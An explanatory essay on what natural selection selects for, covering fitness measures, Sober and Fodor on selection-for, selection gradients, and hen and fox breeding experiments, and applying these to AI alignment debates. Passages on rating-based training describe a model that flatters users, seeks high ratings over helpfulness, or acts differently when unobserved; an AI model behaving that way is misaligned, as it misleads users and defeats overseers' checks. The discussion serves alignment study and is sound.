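Smith and colleagues use the different measures of fitness to work out which strategies tend to evolve in different conditions. They do not claim that evolution maximises any of them. The same strategy often scores highest on different measures, so the disagreement between them does not make fitness meaningless. But someone who says that selection has optimised humans for fitness needs to specify a measure, and the choice could matter for a species that has lived through ice ages, famines and population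 booms.

### Organisms as maximisers

People who study animal behaviour often assume instead that each animal acts as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness. This can be true while average fitness falls. In the invented stand of trees, a plant that grew no trunk would bear 2 fruits instead of 6, so every tree is doing the best it can given what the others do.

Biologists usually think about animals helping their relatives in terms of inclusive fitness. This quantity counts an individual's own offspring plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, with closer relatives counting for more. A worker bee that never reproduces can have high inclusive fitness by helping to raise her sisters.

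Grafen's Formal Darwinism project has tried to give this way of thinking a mathematical foundation. He proved links between the equations for how genes spread and the equations economists use to describe a rational chooser. One is that if all individuals are already doing the best they can, selection has nothing to act on. Another is that if individuals differ in how well they do, genes spread to the extent that they are correlated with doing well.

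Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show organisms will maximise anything. One of his examples is sickle-cell anaemia. A single copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people from malaria, but two copies cause the disease. Suppose people with no copy have roughly 90% of the fitness of people with one, and people with two have roughly 20%. Selection then holds the gene at a frequency of one in nine, at which about 79% of people have no copy, 20% have one and 1% have two. The population is stable, but most of its members have less than the highest possible fitness. A population in which everyone had exactly one copy would have the highest average fitness, but it would not last, because about half of the next generation would inherit either no copies or two.

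In other cases there is no stable end point. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote, and they kill competitors that make neither. Bacteria that make only the antidote then do better, because they don't use resources to make the toxin. Once the toxin has disappeared, making the antidote is also wasteful, and bacteria that make neither take over. These are vulnerable to the toxin, so the cycle can begin again. Each type does better than the one it replaces, and Grafen's links hold throughout, but the bacteria get no closer to an ideal form.

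Peter Hammerstein has proposed that many obstacles to the best outcome are temporary. He compares a population to a streetcar that makes several stops on the way to its terminus. Mutation might eventually supply a gene that protects against malaria without causing anaemia. Birch agrees that this can happen, but only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations occur, and no theorem can guarantee either. He recommends looking for the conditions in which selection produces nearly optimal traits, then checking whether a particular species met them. Some traits come close to the best that was possible, so the conditions must sometimes have been met.

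### Fitness or the traits themselves

Even where a trait comes close to maximising fitness, selection may have targeted the trait rather than fitness. Suppose someone keeps 100 moths and wants them to be pale. Colour depends on one gene with a light and a dark version, and every moth has two copies of the gene. There are 36 light moths with two light copies, 48 intermediate moths with one of each, and 16 dark moths with two dark copies, so the light version makes up 120 of the 200 copies, or 60%.

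The breeder lets all 36 light moths breed, along with 36 of the intermediate ones (75%) and 8 of the dark ones (50%). If each passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light moths contribute 3,600 light copies, the intermediate moths 1,800 of each kind, and the dark moths 800 dark copies. That makes 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, so the light version rises from 60% to 67.5% of all copies. The light version's fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120, or 45 new copies for each old one, and the dark version's is 2,600 ÷ 80, or 32.5.

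The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the two figures measure how strongly. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, because if the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness. Whatever trait a breeder favours ends up with high fitness, because favouring a trait means breeding more from the animals that have it.

The arithmetic is the same when birds affect which moths breed by eating some of them. Most peppered moths in England were once pale, because pale moths were hard for birds to see. When factories blackened some cities with soot, dark moths were better hidden and became common there, and the pale ones returned after the air became cleaner. One could say that selection favoured paleness, then darkness, then paleness again, with no single target behind these changes. Someone who sees selection this way will not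 expect it to produce creatures that want fitness, but may well expect it to produce creatures that want particular things, such as their children's safety, if selection favoured wanting those things.

When a breeder decides that moths should be pale, pale moths have more offspring because of that decision. Among wild moths in a sooty city, however, dark colouring spread because birds overlooked dark moths, which therefore survived more often. Someone who knew only that the tree trunks had turned black could have predicted this by asking which moths would live to breed. The favoured colour varied between places and decades, but in each case it spread because it helped moths to survive and reproduce.

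One could even count the different colours as a single conditional trait, such as being dark on dark bark and pale on pale bark. A complete list of such rules, covering every environment, would amount to a recipe for fitness. No animal could carry such a list, because the rules for conditions that no longer occur would decay through mutation, and a dragonfly with a brain big enough to think about fitness would probably starve. Animals instead inherit a limited set of responses that worked in the conditions their ancestors met.

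Surviving and reproducing are therefore plausibly what selection favours across changing conditions, subject to the qualifications from Birch and from Smith and colleagues. But the animals that selection produces may pursue something else. In most species, the difference between what selection favours and what the animals pursue is invisible because they cannot think about fitness, whereas people can think about it and mostly choose to pursue other things.

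### Contraception and the standard for success

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses this in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He argues that natural selection applied an exact and simple criterion to our ancestors, inclusive genetic fitness, but did not produce people who explicitly pursue it. Human desires led to descendants reliably enough for tens of thousands of years. Then new technology, including contraception, arrived much faster than selection could respond. He concludes that training an AI on an exact criterion will not by itself make it keep pursuing that criterion in new conditions.

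Few of his critics think that people generally try to maximise their genetic fitness. They mostly object that maximising fitness is the wrong standard, and different standards suggest different lessons.

| Standard | How people do by it | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately pursuing genetic fitness | Badly, since very few try | Training on a criterion need not produce a system that pursues it |
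| Still wanting what selection led our ancestors to want | Mostly well | A system trained towards one steady aim may keep it |
| The number of people, or of copies of human genes | Extremely well | A leap in intelligence need not ruin the result that selection favoured |
| Continuing to exist | Well so far | Makeshift motives can work far outside the conditions that formed them |

Judged by what people want, contraception is a weaker example than it looks of humans abandoning natural selection's target. The desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because children need years of care to survive. Our ancestors must also have wanted to look after children, and many people today want children for their own sake. These desires competed with others long before modern contraception. Of 141 births that anthropologists recorded among the Ayoreo, a foraging people of Bolivia, 54 ended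 in infanticide. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed only three children per family. Foragers generally have smaller families than farmers, whose children can start working young.

On this account, selection gave people several desires and a way of weighing them that responds to circumstances. A couple who would rather travel than have a third child are weighing their desires in the same way their ancestors did. The desire for children also persists. In a 2022 survey, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. The other 78% had children, wanted them or had not ruled them out.

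This is good evidence that people have always limited their families, but limiting a family did not always mean leaving fewer descendants. Suppose a forager can carry only one small child. If she raises one, it has an 80% chance of growing up. If she raises two at once, each has a 30% chance, so she can expect only 0.6 surviving children instead of 0.8. The smaller family is therefore the fitter choice. A well-off couple who stop at two today could usually raise several more, so stopping does leave them with fewer descendants. Their desires may be the same ones that selection favoured, but in modern conditions those desires no longer lead people to have as many children as they could, which is enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

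### Counting people, genes or years

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* makes the most confident case that humans are a success. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted event in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. The essay measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and scores humans more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. It argues that individual motives do not matter if the overall result is this good. On this view, a real failure would be a species that became so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out. If that were common, we might expect to find the ruins of civilisations built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, but nobody has found any.

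The essay acknowledges that this evidence is biased, because we would not be here to look for ruins if our ancestors had failed. The absence of ruins is also weak evidence if no other species on Earth ever became intelligent enough to face the danger.

Readers of the essay objected that selection favours versions of a gene that become more common relative to their rivals, not a large total number of genes. One reader imagined a gene A whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, although every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. A gene B has the opposite effects. In a species that has filled its habitat, A will spread to everyone and B will vanish, even if A eventually drives the species to extinction. The essay's author replied that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene like A can cause its own extinction by spreading. That is true, but selection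 among the members of a population is usually much faster, and the readers' description is closer to how most biologists use the term "selection".

If relative frequency is the standard, however, humanity as a whole can neither succeed nor fail by it. When one version of a human gene becomes more common, another becomes rarer, so their average frequency stays the same. Only individuals and their genes can succeed or fail by this standard, and most people who could have more children do not have them.

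Selection may eventually change that. Suppose that 1% of people belong to families that have three surviving children per couple, that everyone else has two, and that children always have families the same size as their parents did. The ratio of large families to small ones would grow 1.5-fold each generation, so the two groups would be equal in size after about 11 generations, or less than 300 years. Children do not always follow their parents, though. One reader pointed out that communities with high birth rates are open to outside influence, and that culture can change much faster than genes.

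One can also widen the standard from genes to existence in general, so that it covers even ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of a mountain. People try neither to exist for as long as possible nor to have as many children as possible. Yet humanity, if it does not destroy itself first, has a chance of spreading to other stars. That would be an extraordinary success by this standard, and all the more surprising for creatures whose urges served them well in the Stone Age.

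The history that fits this broader standard also fits many others. It is consistent with selection for copies in DNA, for copies in any molecule that works like DNA, and for the persistence of a pattern in any form. Until now, the same outcomes have met all three standards. If people one day replaced their bodies with computer simulations, the outcome would be a great success by the third standard and a complete failure by the first two. The past record doesn't show which standard is the true aim of natural selection. It makes more sense to ask which one most resembles the relation between an AI and the people who train it, and the answer depends on how they train it.

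### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Those who think people have kept their evolved desires tend to find the comparison between evolution and AI training reassuring. They point out that selection favoured different traits at different times, whereas a developer who trains a program to classify pictures rewards the same thing throughout. Selection for caring about children produced people who care about children, and they still do in cities and offices. An AI whose training rewarded only care for human welfare might hold to that even more firmly, since it would have no competing desires.

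The contrast between changing and constant criteria is less clear than it seems. AlphaGo, a program that beat some of the world's best players at the board game Go, trained partly by playing against versions of itself. In such training, a tactic may win for a while and then stop working when the opponents learn to answer it, so the rewarded tactics change even though winning is always what is rewarded. Similarly, selection first favoured bacteria that made the toxin and later favoured those that did not, but it favoured leaving descendants throughout, and making the toxin was a way to do that.

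A more important difference is that our ancestors could not have represented genetic fitness, since nobody knew about genes, whereas developers can start with a system that already understands their aim. That removes one obstacle, but a system can understand an aim without wanting to pursue it, just as many people now understand genetic fitness and have no wish to maximise their own.

It also matters how far behaviour is likely to move from its original purpose. People wiped out smallpox less than two centuries after the first vaccine, using laboratories and international organisations unlike anything in their evolutionary past. They were still acting on old motives, such as fear of death and concern for others, and an ancient Babylonian would probably have approved of the result. Some critics of Yudkowsky's comparison therefore accept that training cannot guarantee the intended behaviour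 in new conditions, but deny that the human case gives any reason to expect behaviour we would not recognise.

The smallpox example is reassuring mainly because we share the motives behind it. Abstract motives like curiosity or fear don't specify particular actions, so new knowledge or power can quickly change what someone does. Berglas's paperclip machine, for example, would stop making paperclips once its owners could no longer turn it off, even though its motives had not changed.

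Humans are also only one case, which cannot show how often selection produces minds that care about something other than what they were selected for. Yudkowsky's conclusion does not depend on knowing how often this happens, because he expects the first critical attempt to decide the outcome. MIRI's list says that people might solve the problem if they had a hundred years and as many attempts as they needed, and it does not call the problem impossible in principle.

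## Whether the trait that was selected for can be identified

Anyone who says that people no longer pursue what selection favoured in their ancestors has to know what that was. This is hard to find out because an animal that breeds passes on heritable features that didn't help it as well as those that did. If two features always occurred together in its ancestors, both became common at the same rate, regardless of which one helped them breed.

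### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) returns to a toy he first used in 1984 to explain the difference between a trait that is selected for and one that comes along with it. The toy holds red, yellow and green balls and a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Balls of the same colour are the same size, with red the largest and green the smallest. When a child shakes the toy with all the balls at the top, the green balls fall to the bottom, the yellow ones stop in the middle and the red ones stay at the top.

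The toy sorted the balls by colour as neatly as by size, but the green balls fell because they were small enough to fit through the holes, not because they were green. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* smallness only. Among organisms, there is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, and selection for the trait if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. When animals with hearts replaced animals without them, there was selection of both pumping blood and making a thumping noise, but presumably selection for pumping only.

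A useless trait can spread with a useful one in two common ways. A single gene may affect both traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. Or two genes may lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both, so selection for the useful one also spreads the other, which is called genetic hitchhiking.

For many purposes, it is enough to know about selection of a trait. The earlier calculation of how the B's displace the A's used only their numbers of offspring, so the result would be the same whether the B's had sharper eyes or thicker skins. Lewontin, reviewing Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's book in The New York Review of Books, describes experiments with flies that carried different types of chromosome. Researchers started large laboratory populations with the types in very different proportions from those in nature. Within a few generations the proportions changed in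 repeatable ways, which showed that selection was happening but not what it was for.

Which trait was selected for matters when traits that used to occur together no longer do. If someone adds a small red ball to the toy, only a person who knows that the toy sorts by size rather than by color can predict that the ball will fall to the bottom. Similarly, a creature's behavior in a new environment may depend on which of several things made its ancestors successful.

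### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks out its tongue at passing flies. It also snaps at a small dark pellet moving past its eyes, but ignores dead flies that lie still. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some fibres in the frog's optic nerve respond mainly to small dark objects moving across its field of view. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this mechanism evolved to catch flies, food, or small dark moving things, which were nearly always the same in the ponds where frogs evolved.

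An experiment can show what triggers a behaviour. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a web supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mentions studies of beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced. Sound therefore triggers the repairs. It would be odd to conclude that selection favoured these beavers for responding to a sound and not for keeping their ponds full.

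Sober's causal test rules out the answer that there was selection for catching flies in particular. If equally nutritious beetles of the same size had replaced the flies, snapping at them would have fed the frogs just as well. But the test doesn't rule out either of the other two answers, that there was selection for snapping at small dark moving things or for catching food. Frogs with this mechanism would have missed prey that was large or still, and catching prey that contained no nourishment would not have helped them. By snapping at small dark moving things they caught food, and by eating it they survived to breed. These are links in a single causal chain, unlike a heart's noise, which is a side effect of pumping, and there was selection for each of them.

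Philosophers who think that evolution determines what the frog's nerve signal represents therefore have to pick a link. Millikan picks food. She asks what had to be present for the parts that use the signal, the tongue and the digestive system, to do their job in the way that explains why they evolved. On this view, a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake, which is also what most people would say. One problem is that the signal then represents something the frog can't detect, since it would fire just as readily for lead pellets. It is also hard to justify stopping at food, because the prey had to be free of deadly poison too, and the frog can't detect that either.

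Neander says the frog's signal represents the small dark moving thing, because responding to such things is what the frog's visual system does when it works properly. This is close to how scientists who study the frog's eye describe it. But on this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly and is merely unlucky. The frog makes a mistake only if its visual system malfunctions, for instance by firing when nothing is there. This counts considerably against her view, since the pellet was the standard example of an animal's mistake. One could also pick an earlier step in the causal chain and say that the signal represents a small shadow moving across the retina. Neander answers that the frog responds to the shadow as a way of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

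Dretske thought that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and he accepted that there may be no single such thing in an animal with only one fixed way of detecting something. A frog that could also learn to recognise flies by their buzzing, and later by their smell, would respond to sights, sounds and smells that had little in common except that they came from flies. It would then be natural to say that the frog's state represented flies. A drawback of this view is that ordinary frogs, which snap by reflex, represent nothing definite. Fodor's question about when the learning period ends also applies to this view.

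Learning more about the past would not settle this disagreement, because the three philosophers could agree on everything that happened to the frog's ancestors and still disagree about which part of that history gives the signal its meaning.

### An argument from traits that never separate

Fodor had long objected that selection can count how many flies a frog eats but is indifferent to how anyone describes them. He later turned this into an attack on the theory of natural selection itself. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, argue that the theory cannot explain how selection could be for one of two traits that always occur together. Sober sets out the argument roughly as follows, for two traits T and T* that exactly the same members of a population have:

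1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, then T would spread and T* would not if the two traits were separated.
2. This can be true only if a mind does the selecting, or if there are laws about which traits are selected for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.
5. So it is false that there is selection for T but not for T*.

The argument requires a mind or a law because identifying the trait that was selected for depends on what would happen if the traits were separated. They never separate in the actual population, so nothing that happens there shows what would happen if they did. A breeder can settle the matter by having one trait in mind, and a law can settle it because laws also cover cases that never arise. The law of gravity, for instance, implies how fast a plate would have fallen if someone had dropped it.

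Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini doubt that there are laws about which traits raise fitness, because a trait's effect depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Some creatures benefit from being large and others from being small. Fodor compared evolutionary success to getting rich, which people have done through inheritance, greed, highway robbery and luck, and which no general theory explains.

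In replies to critics written for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call it preposterous to deny that one of two linked traits can be the cause of fitness, or that scientists can find out which. Someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which was responsible by trying each alone. But selection cannot run experiments, and they claim that it can respond only to the correlation between traits and fitness, which is identical for two traits that always occur together.

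Sober replies that selection for pumping blood means that pumping blood causes animals to survive and reproduce better, so selection does not have to recognise anything. If there is a fact about which trait does this, as Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree, there is a fact about which trait is selected for. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar reply in the *Boston Review*. Dark colouring causes moths in a sooty city to leave more offspring, and they held that causation distinguishes the colouring from any trait that merely accompanies it. According to a passage quoted in *Useful gathering* (2010), they also held that selection-for is "extensional" in the only way that matters to evolutionary biology, meaning that what is selected for does not depend on how anyone describes it.

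Fodor objected that this leaves out the mechanism. A telephone's ringer is by definition something that incoming calls cause to ring, but some mechanism still has to make it ring when a call comes in. He was right, but nature has plenty of such mechanisms. In the toy, large balls cannot get through small holes, and in the sooty city, birds overlook dark moths. In an earlier paper, Fodor himself described a version of the toy with round and square marbles and said that the device's structure makes it true that a round marble of another colour would have passed through. Sober (2008) asks in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* why mechanisms in the wild could not do the same. If they can, something other than a mind or a law can settle which trait was selected for.

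Sober also thinks there are laws about selection, though biologists call them models. His example is Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population of 300 males and 100 females produces 1,200 young. Each has one father and one mother, so males average 4 offspring and females average 12. A parent that produces only daughters can expect three times as many grandchildren as one that produces the same number of sons. So whenever males are in the majority, there is selection for producing daughters, provided that mating is random and that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. This law holds for any species that meets the conditions, including species that never existed. It covers only one kind of trait, but physics also has separate laws for gravity and electricity.

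Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini have a better objection to Sober's definition. If "selected for" means "causes reproductive success", then saying that a trait was selected for because it caused reproductive success explains nothing. It is like saying that John is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man. This is correct, but biologists usually want to explain why a trait is common now. Pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and this can help explain the separate fact that their descendants have hearts.

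The argument therefore does not rule out selection for just one of two traits that always occur together, though finding out which one remains a practical problem. Scientists can sometimes separate the traits by experiment. Sober suggests muffling the sound of some hearts while letting them pump, and stopping others from pumping while keeping the noise. Geneticists can disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. Some pairs of traits, such as a polar bear's whiteness and its match with the snow, can be separated only if the surroundings change. A reader commenting on Why Evolution Is True's *Two philosophers review What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) proposed painting the environment brown and waiting to see whether genes for brown coats became more common.

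### Measuring selection on two traits at once

In wild populations, traits that usually go together often separate slightly without anyone's help. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method in 1983 that uses these small differences. Its formula is

β = P⁻¹S

Here S lists each trait's average among the survivors minus its average before selection. P is a table of how much each trait varies and how closely the traits vary together. Multiplying S by the inverse of P, written P⁻¹, removes the effect of those correlations and gives β, a list of selection gradients. Each gradient measures how strongly a trait is associated with fitness among individuals that are alike in the other measured traits.

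Imagine lizards in which leg length and body length have a correlation of 0.8. Both traits are standardised, which means that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the lizards typically differ. After a hard winter, the survivors have legs that are 0.5 units longer than the old average and bodies that are 0.4 units longer. Judged by these shifts alone, selection seems to have favoured both. But each shift combines the direct effect of one trait with 0.8 times the direct effect of the other:

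0.5 = β₁ + 0.8β₂

0.4 = 0.8β₁ + β₂

Multiplying the equation for legs by 0.8 gives 0.4 = 0.8β₁ + 0.64β₂. Subtracting this from the equation for bodies leaves 0 = 0.36β₂, so β₂ is 0 and β₁ is 0.5. Among lizards with equally long legs, those with longer bodies survived no better. Average body length increased only because lizards with long legs tend to have long bodies.

Selection can also act on a trait without shifting its average. If the gradients were 0.5 for legs and −0.4 for bodies, average body length would not change, because the harm from long bodies would cancel the benefit of the long legs that went with them. Peter and Rosemary Grant's group found a more extreme case among finches on Daphne Major, in the Galápagos. The birds that survived a drought in 1977 had deeper and wider beaks on average than the population before it. But the gradient for width was negative, so among birds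 with equally deep beaks and similar bodies, those with narrower beaks were more likely to survive.

The method fails when the correlation is exactly 1, because P then has no inverse. Both shifts must be equal, say 0.5, and both equations become 0.5 = β₁ + β₂. Gradients of 0.5 and 0 fit this, but so do 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 and 0.25. More data from the same population would not help, because none of its members has one trait without the other.

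A correlation close to 1 is almost as bad as a perfect one, because a small error in measuring the shifts can change which trait appears to have been selected for. At a correlation of 0.99, shifts of 0.5 and 0.495 standard deviations give gradients of 0.5 and 0. If the second shift were measured as 0.505, an error of one hundredth of a standard deviation, the gradients would be about 0 and 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, the same error changes each gradient by less than 0.03.

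### Unmeasured traits and lost environments

A gradient can only correct for traits that someone has measured. Perhaps stamina saved the lizards, and lizards with stamina tend to have long legs. Leg length would then have a gradient of 0.5 even if it made no difference to survival, and that gradient might drop to zero once a biologist measured stamina too. There is always another trait to measure, and *The natures of selection* (Lewens, 2010) argues that there is no good principled way to decide which features of a population count as contributors to fitness. Some answers are still better than others, since an experiment could show that lengthening a lizard's legs doesn't help it survive. But a gradient always depends on which traits someone chose to measure.

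The environment also has to still be available to study. Even for the peppered moth, confirming the cause took decades. Lewontin's review notes that faulty methods had put the textbook explanation in doubt. A larger experiment by Michael Majerus, which colleagues published in 2012 after his death, supported the explanation by finding that birds in a now unpolluted part of Cambridgeshire ate dark moths more often than pale ones.

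Nobody can repeat this for the first frogs, which lived roughly 200 million years ago. A biologist can measure which traits help frogs survive today, but ponds, predators and insects have changed, and a trait may persist for a different reason than the one that first made it common. DNA helps only a little, because it can show that a stretch of chromosome spread faster than chance would explain, but the stretch often contains several variants, and the sequence doesn't show how any of them affected the animals.

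Human desires raise the same difficulty. Selection may have favoured wanting children of one's own, or wanting to look after any small, helpless creature nearby. In a small band of foragers, that creature was usually one's own child or a relative's. Someone who keeps cats and has no children satisfies only the second desire, but this does not show which one selection favoured in her ancestors.

### Scores that fit more than one trait

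Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think breeding avoids the problem, because we can ask the breeder which trait they selected for. People who bred animals for better wool or more milk also got floppy ears, curly tails and piebald coats, but nobody thinks they were breeding for those traits.

But a breeder's aim can differ from the trait that determines which plants or animals breed. Suppose a grower wants wheat that tolerates drought, and saves seed from the plants that are still green at the end of a dry summer. Some are green because they have deep roots, and others because they ripen late. The grower knows both the aim (drought tolerance) and the score (greenness on a certain day). But by Sober's definition, selection was for whatever kept the plants green, so if most of the green plants were late ripeners, it was largely for ripening late. The grower can still find out which trait the score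 favoured much more easily than someone studying the ancestors of frogs can, by digging up some roots or recording when each plant ripens.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes a similar ambiguity in training AI. Developers adjust a language model, a program that produces text, to give more of the answers that people rate highly. The paper argues that the training data fit two targets equally well: doing what is helpful, and doing what makes people say the model is helpful.

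However, the two targets fit the data equally well only where the raters judge correctly. Suppose training uses 1,000 questions. For 950 of them, the rater likes the most helpful answer best, but for the other 50 the rater prefers a flattering answer that is wrong. A model that always gives the most helpful answer gets 950 top ratings, while one that always gives the answer the rater will like best gets 1,000, so the ratings favour pleasing the rater. If the developers find the 50 questions and remove them, both models get 950 out of 950. The ratings then favour neither target, and are as uninformative as the lizards' measurements would be at a correlation of 1.

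*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* suggests that today's models have something like a basic impulse to flatter users, comparable to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts. It also claims that models are learning to do whatever earns a thumbs-up from users, rather than what is good for them. It offers no experiment to support either claim, and the two claims describe different kinds of model. A model that aimed at approval would flatter people to get it, while a model with only the impulse would praise them without aiming at anything. Telling the two apart would require cases in which praise annoys the user.

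Developers can create such cases, whereas biologists studying the frog's past cannot. They can write a question that shows the user believes something they know to be false, and see whether the model corrects the user. They can also keep the 50 misleading questions but have experts rate the answers correctly. A model that gives answers the original raters would like would then get only 950 top ratings, while a helpful one would get all 1,000.

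However carefully people correct the ratings, they cannot rule out that a model is aiming at whatever earns a high rating. Such a model would also get all 1,000, because it would give the experts what they wanted. To distinguish it from a helpful model, people would have to observe how it behaves when nobody is rating it, or at least when it has no sign that anybody is.

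## What breeding for a chosen trait does, and whether AI development resembles it

Breeders were choosing by imperfect scores long before AI developers were. They pick parents by what they can see or count, and they can predict roughly how much of the parents' advantage will reappear in the offspring. The usual rule is the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential, *S*, is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation. The response, *R*, is how far their offspring are above that same average. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genes whose effects add up, which are the effects parents reliably pass on. If the parents are 10 units above average and the heritability is 0.3, the offspring will be 3 units above average. The parents' other 7 units came from things like good food, luck, or combinations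 of genes that mating broke up.

Some traits that are very important to farmers barely respond to selective breeding. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* estimates the heritability of mortality in laying hens at between 3.2% and 9.9%. If 40% of a flock dies within a year and the breeder uses only survivors as parents, the selection differential is 40 percentage points. But with a heritability of 5%, mortality in the next generation falls by only 2 points, to 38%.

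Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, use the equation in another form:

response = intensity × accuracy × genetic spread

Intensity is how extreme the chosen parents are by the breeder's score, and genetic spread is how much the animals differ in what they can pass on. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and an animal's inherited merit for the trait the breeder wants. When the breeder scores that trait directly, both forms give the same answer. If the accuracy is zero, breeding doesn't improve the wanted trait, and if it is negative, the trait gets worse.

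Selection can also change traits that nobody scored, through pleiotropy or hitchhiking. Breeders call this a correlated response. For example, if animals whose genes give them one more unit of the scored trait tend to have genes for half a unit less of another trait, then selection that raises the scored trait by 3 units lowers the other by 1.5.

### Hens chosen by the cage

Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers have often trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) describes an attempt he began in 1982 to breed the problem out of White Leghorns. He housed each rooster's daughters together, nine to a cage according to Ellen and colleagues, and kept or rejected each family as a whole.

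| | Second generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed, over the year | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs, roughly 90 of 146, came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate, 348 days would have yielded about 181 eggs.

Choosing whole families worked because a hen's genes affect her cage mates as well as herself. Ellen and colleagues add up the two effects. In a group of *n* animals,

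total effect = effect on itself + (*n* − 1) × effect on each companion

Suppose an aggressive hen lays 10 more eggs than a peaceful one but causes each of her eight cage mates to lay 3 fewer. Her cage then produces 14 fewer eggs in total (10 − 24 = −14). A breeder who picks the best layer in each cage will pick her, and the flock's output will fall, while a breeder who compares the output of whole cages will reject her cage.

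In ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), Muir said that in the first generations his hens improved by more than the selection differential. This seems impossible under the breeder's equation, since heritability cannot exceed 1. He attributes it to the hens' effects on one another, which could work as follows, using invented numbers. If a hen's genes typically raise or lower each companion's total by 2 eggs, the effects of eight unrelated companions partly cancel, and together they change her own total by only about 6. But if breeding improves the whole flock's genes so that each hen adds 2 eggs to every companion's total, she gains 16 from her eight companions.

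ProSocial World also tells a more dramatic version of the story, in which Muir bred a second line from the most productive hen in each cage. After several generations, six of the nine hens in one cage were dead and the other three had plucked each other bare. The summary of Muir's 1996 paper mentions no such line, only an unselected control in one-bird cages, and Muir says in the interview that egg producers could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg. His later experiment with Japanese quail is safer to rely on. He bred two lines for body weight in groups of 16, counting only a bird's effect on its own weight in one line and its effects on the whole group in the other. After six generations, Ellen and colleagues report, the line bred for group effects had become heavier but the other had not. Deaths in that other line had also increased, by about a third of a bird per hatch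 according to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*.

The fall in the hens' mortality from 68% to 8.8% may not be entirely genetic. Mortality from pecking depends heavily on conditions, and Ellen and colleagues found a 20% difference in survival between birds of the same generation at two locations. Their own experiment, within a commercial breeding programme, had much smaller effects. Hens bred for long survival outlived unselected hens by 13 days in one generation and 19 in another, but died 12 days sooner in a third. But selection there was weak, because the company had to choose parents before most of the deaths.

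A companion paper on behaviour, Craig and Muir's *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), makes a fairer comparison than the one with single cages. After seven generations, the selected hens, unselected hens from the same stock and a commercial strain lived in identical cages of twelve with their beaks intact. The selected hens fought the least and the commercial hens the most. But when the researchers staged contests between pairs of birds, the selected hens were as aggressive as the unselected ones, and the selected roosters were more aggressive than unselected roosters. Muir's score had depended on eggs and deaths in the hens' cages, which a rooster's behaviour towards a strange rooster did not affect.

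So the breeding had made cage life more peaceful without removing the capacity to fight. It probably changed when the hens fought, or how readily they fought familiar birds.

### Foxes chosen for tameness

The Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev selected foxes directly for their behaviour. In 1959 his team began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms, and in each generation it bred from the roughly 5% of males and 20% of females that reacted best to people (*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*). Most of the first foxes were afraid of people, aggressive towards them, or both, although a few were merely curious. *Human Social Evolution* reports that several generations later, the foxes typically sought people out.

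The breeder's equation shows how a population can move past nearly all its founders in so short a time. Suppose tameness follows a bell curve and has a heritability of 0.3. The tamest 5% of males are on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the tamest 20% of females are 1.40 above it, so the parents average 1.73. Multiplying this by the heritability gives a gain of about 0.52 standard deviations per generation. If this continues for six generations, the average fox will be tamer than about 999 in every 1,000 of the original population, and Belyaev started with only 130 foxes. This doesn't require new genes, because mating can bring together existing genes that each make a fox slightly calmer and were scattered among many foxes.

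The foxes also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations some had white spots, floppy ears and curly tails. Many domestic animals share such features, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. The experiment became the standard evidence that selection for tameness alone produces them.

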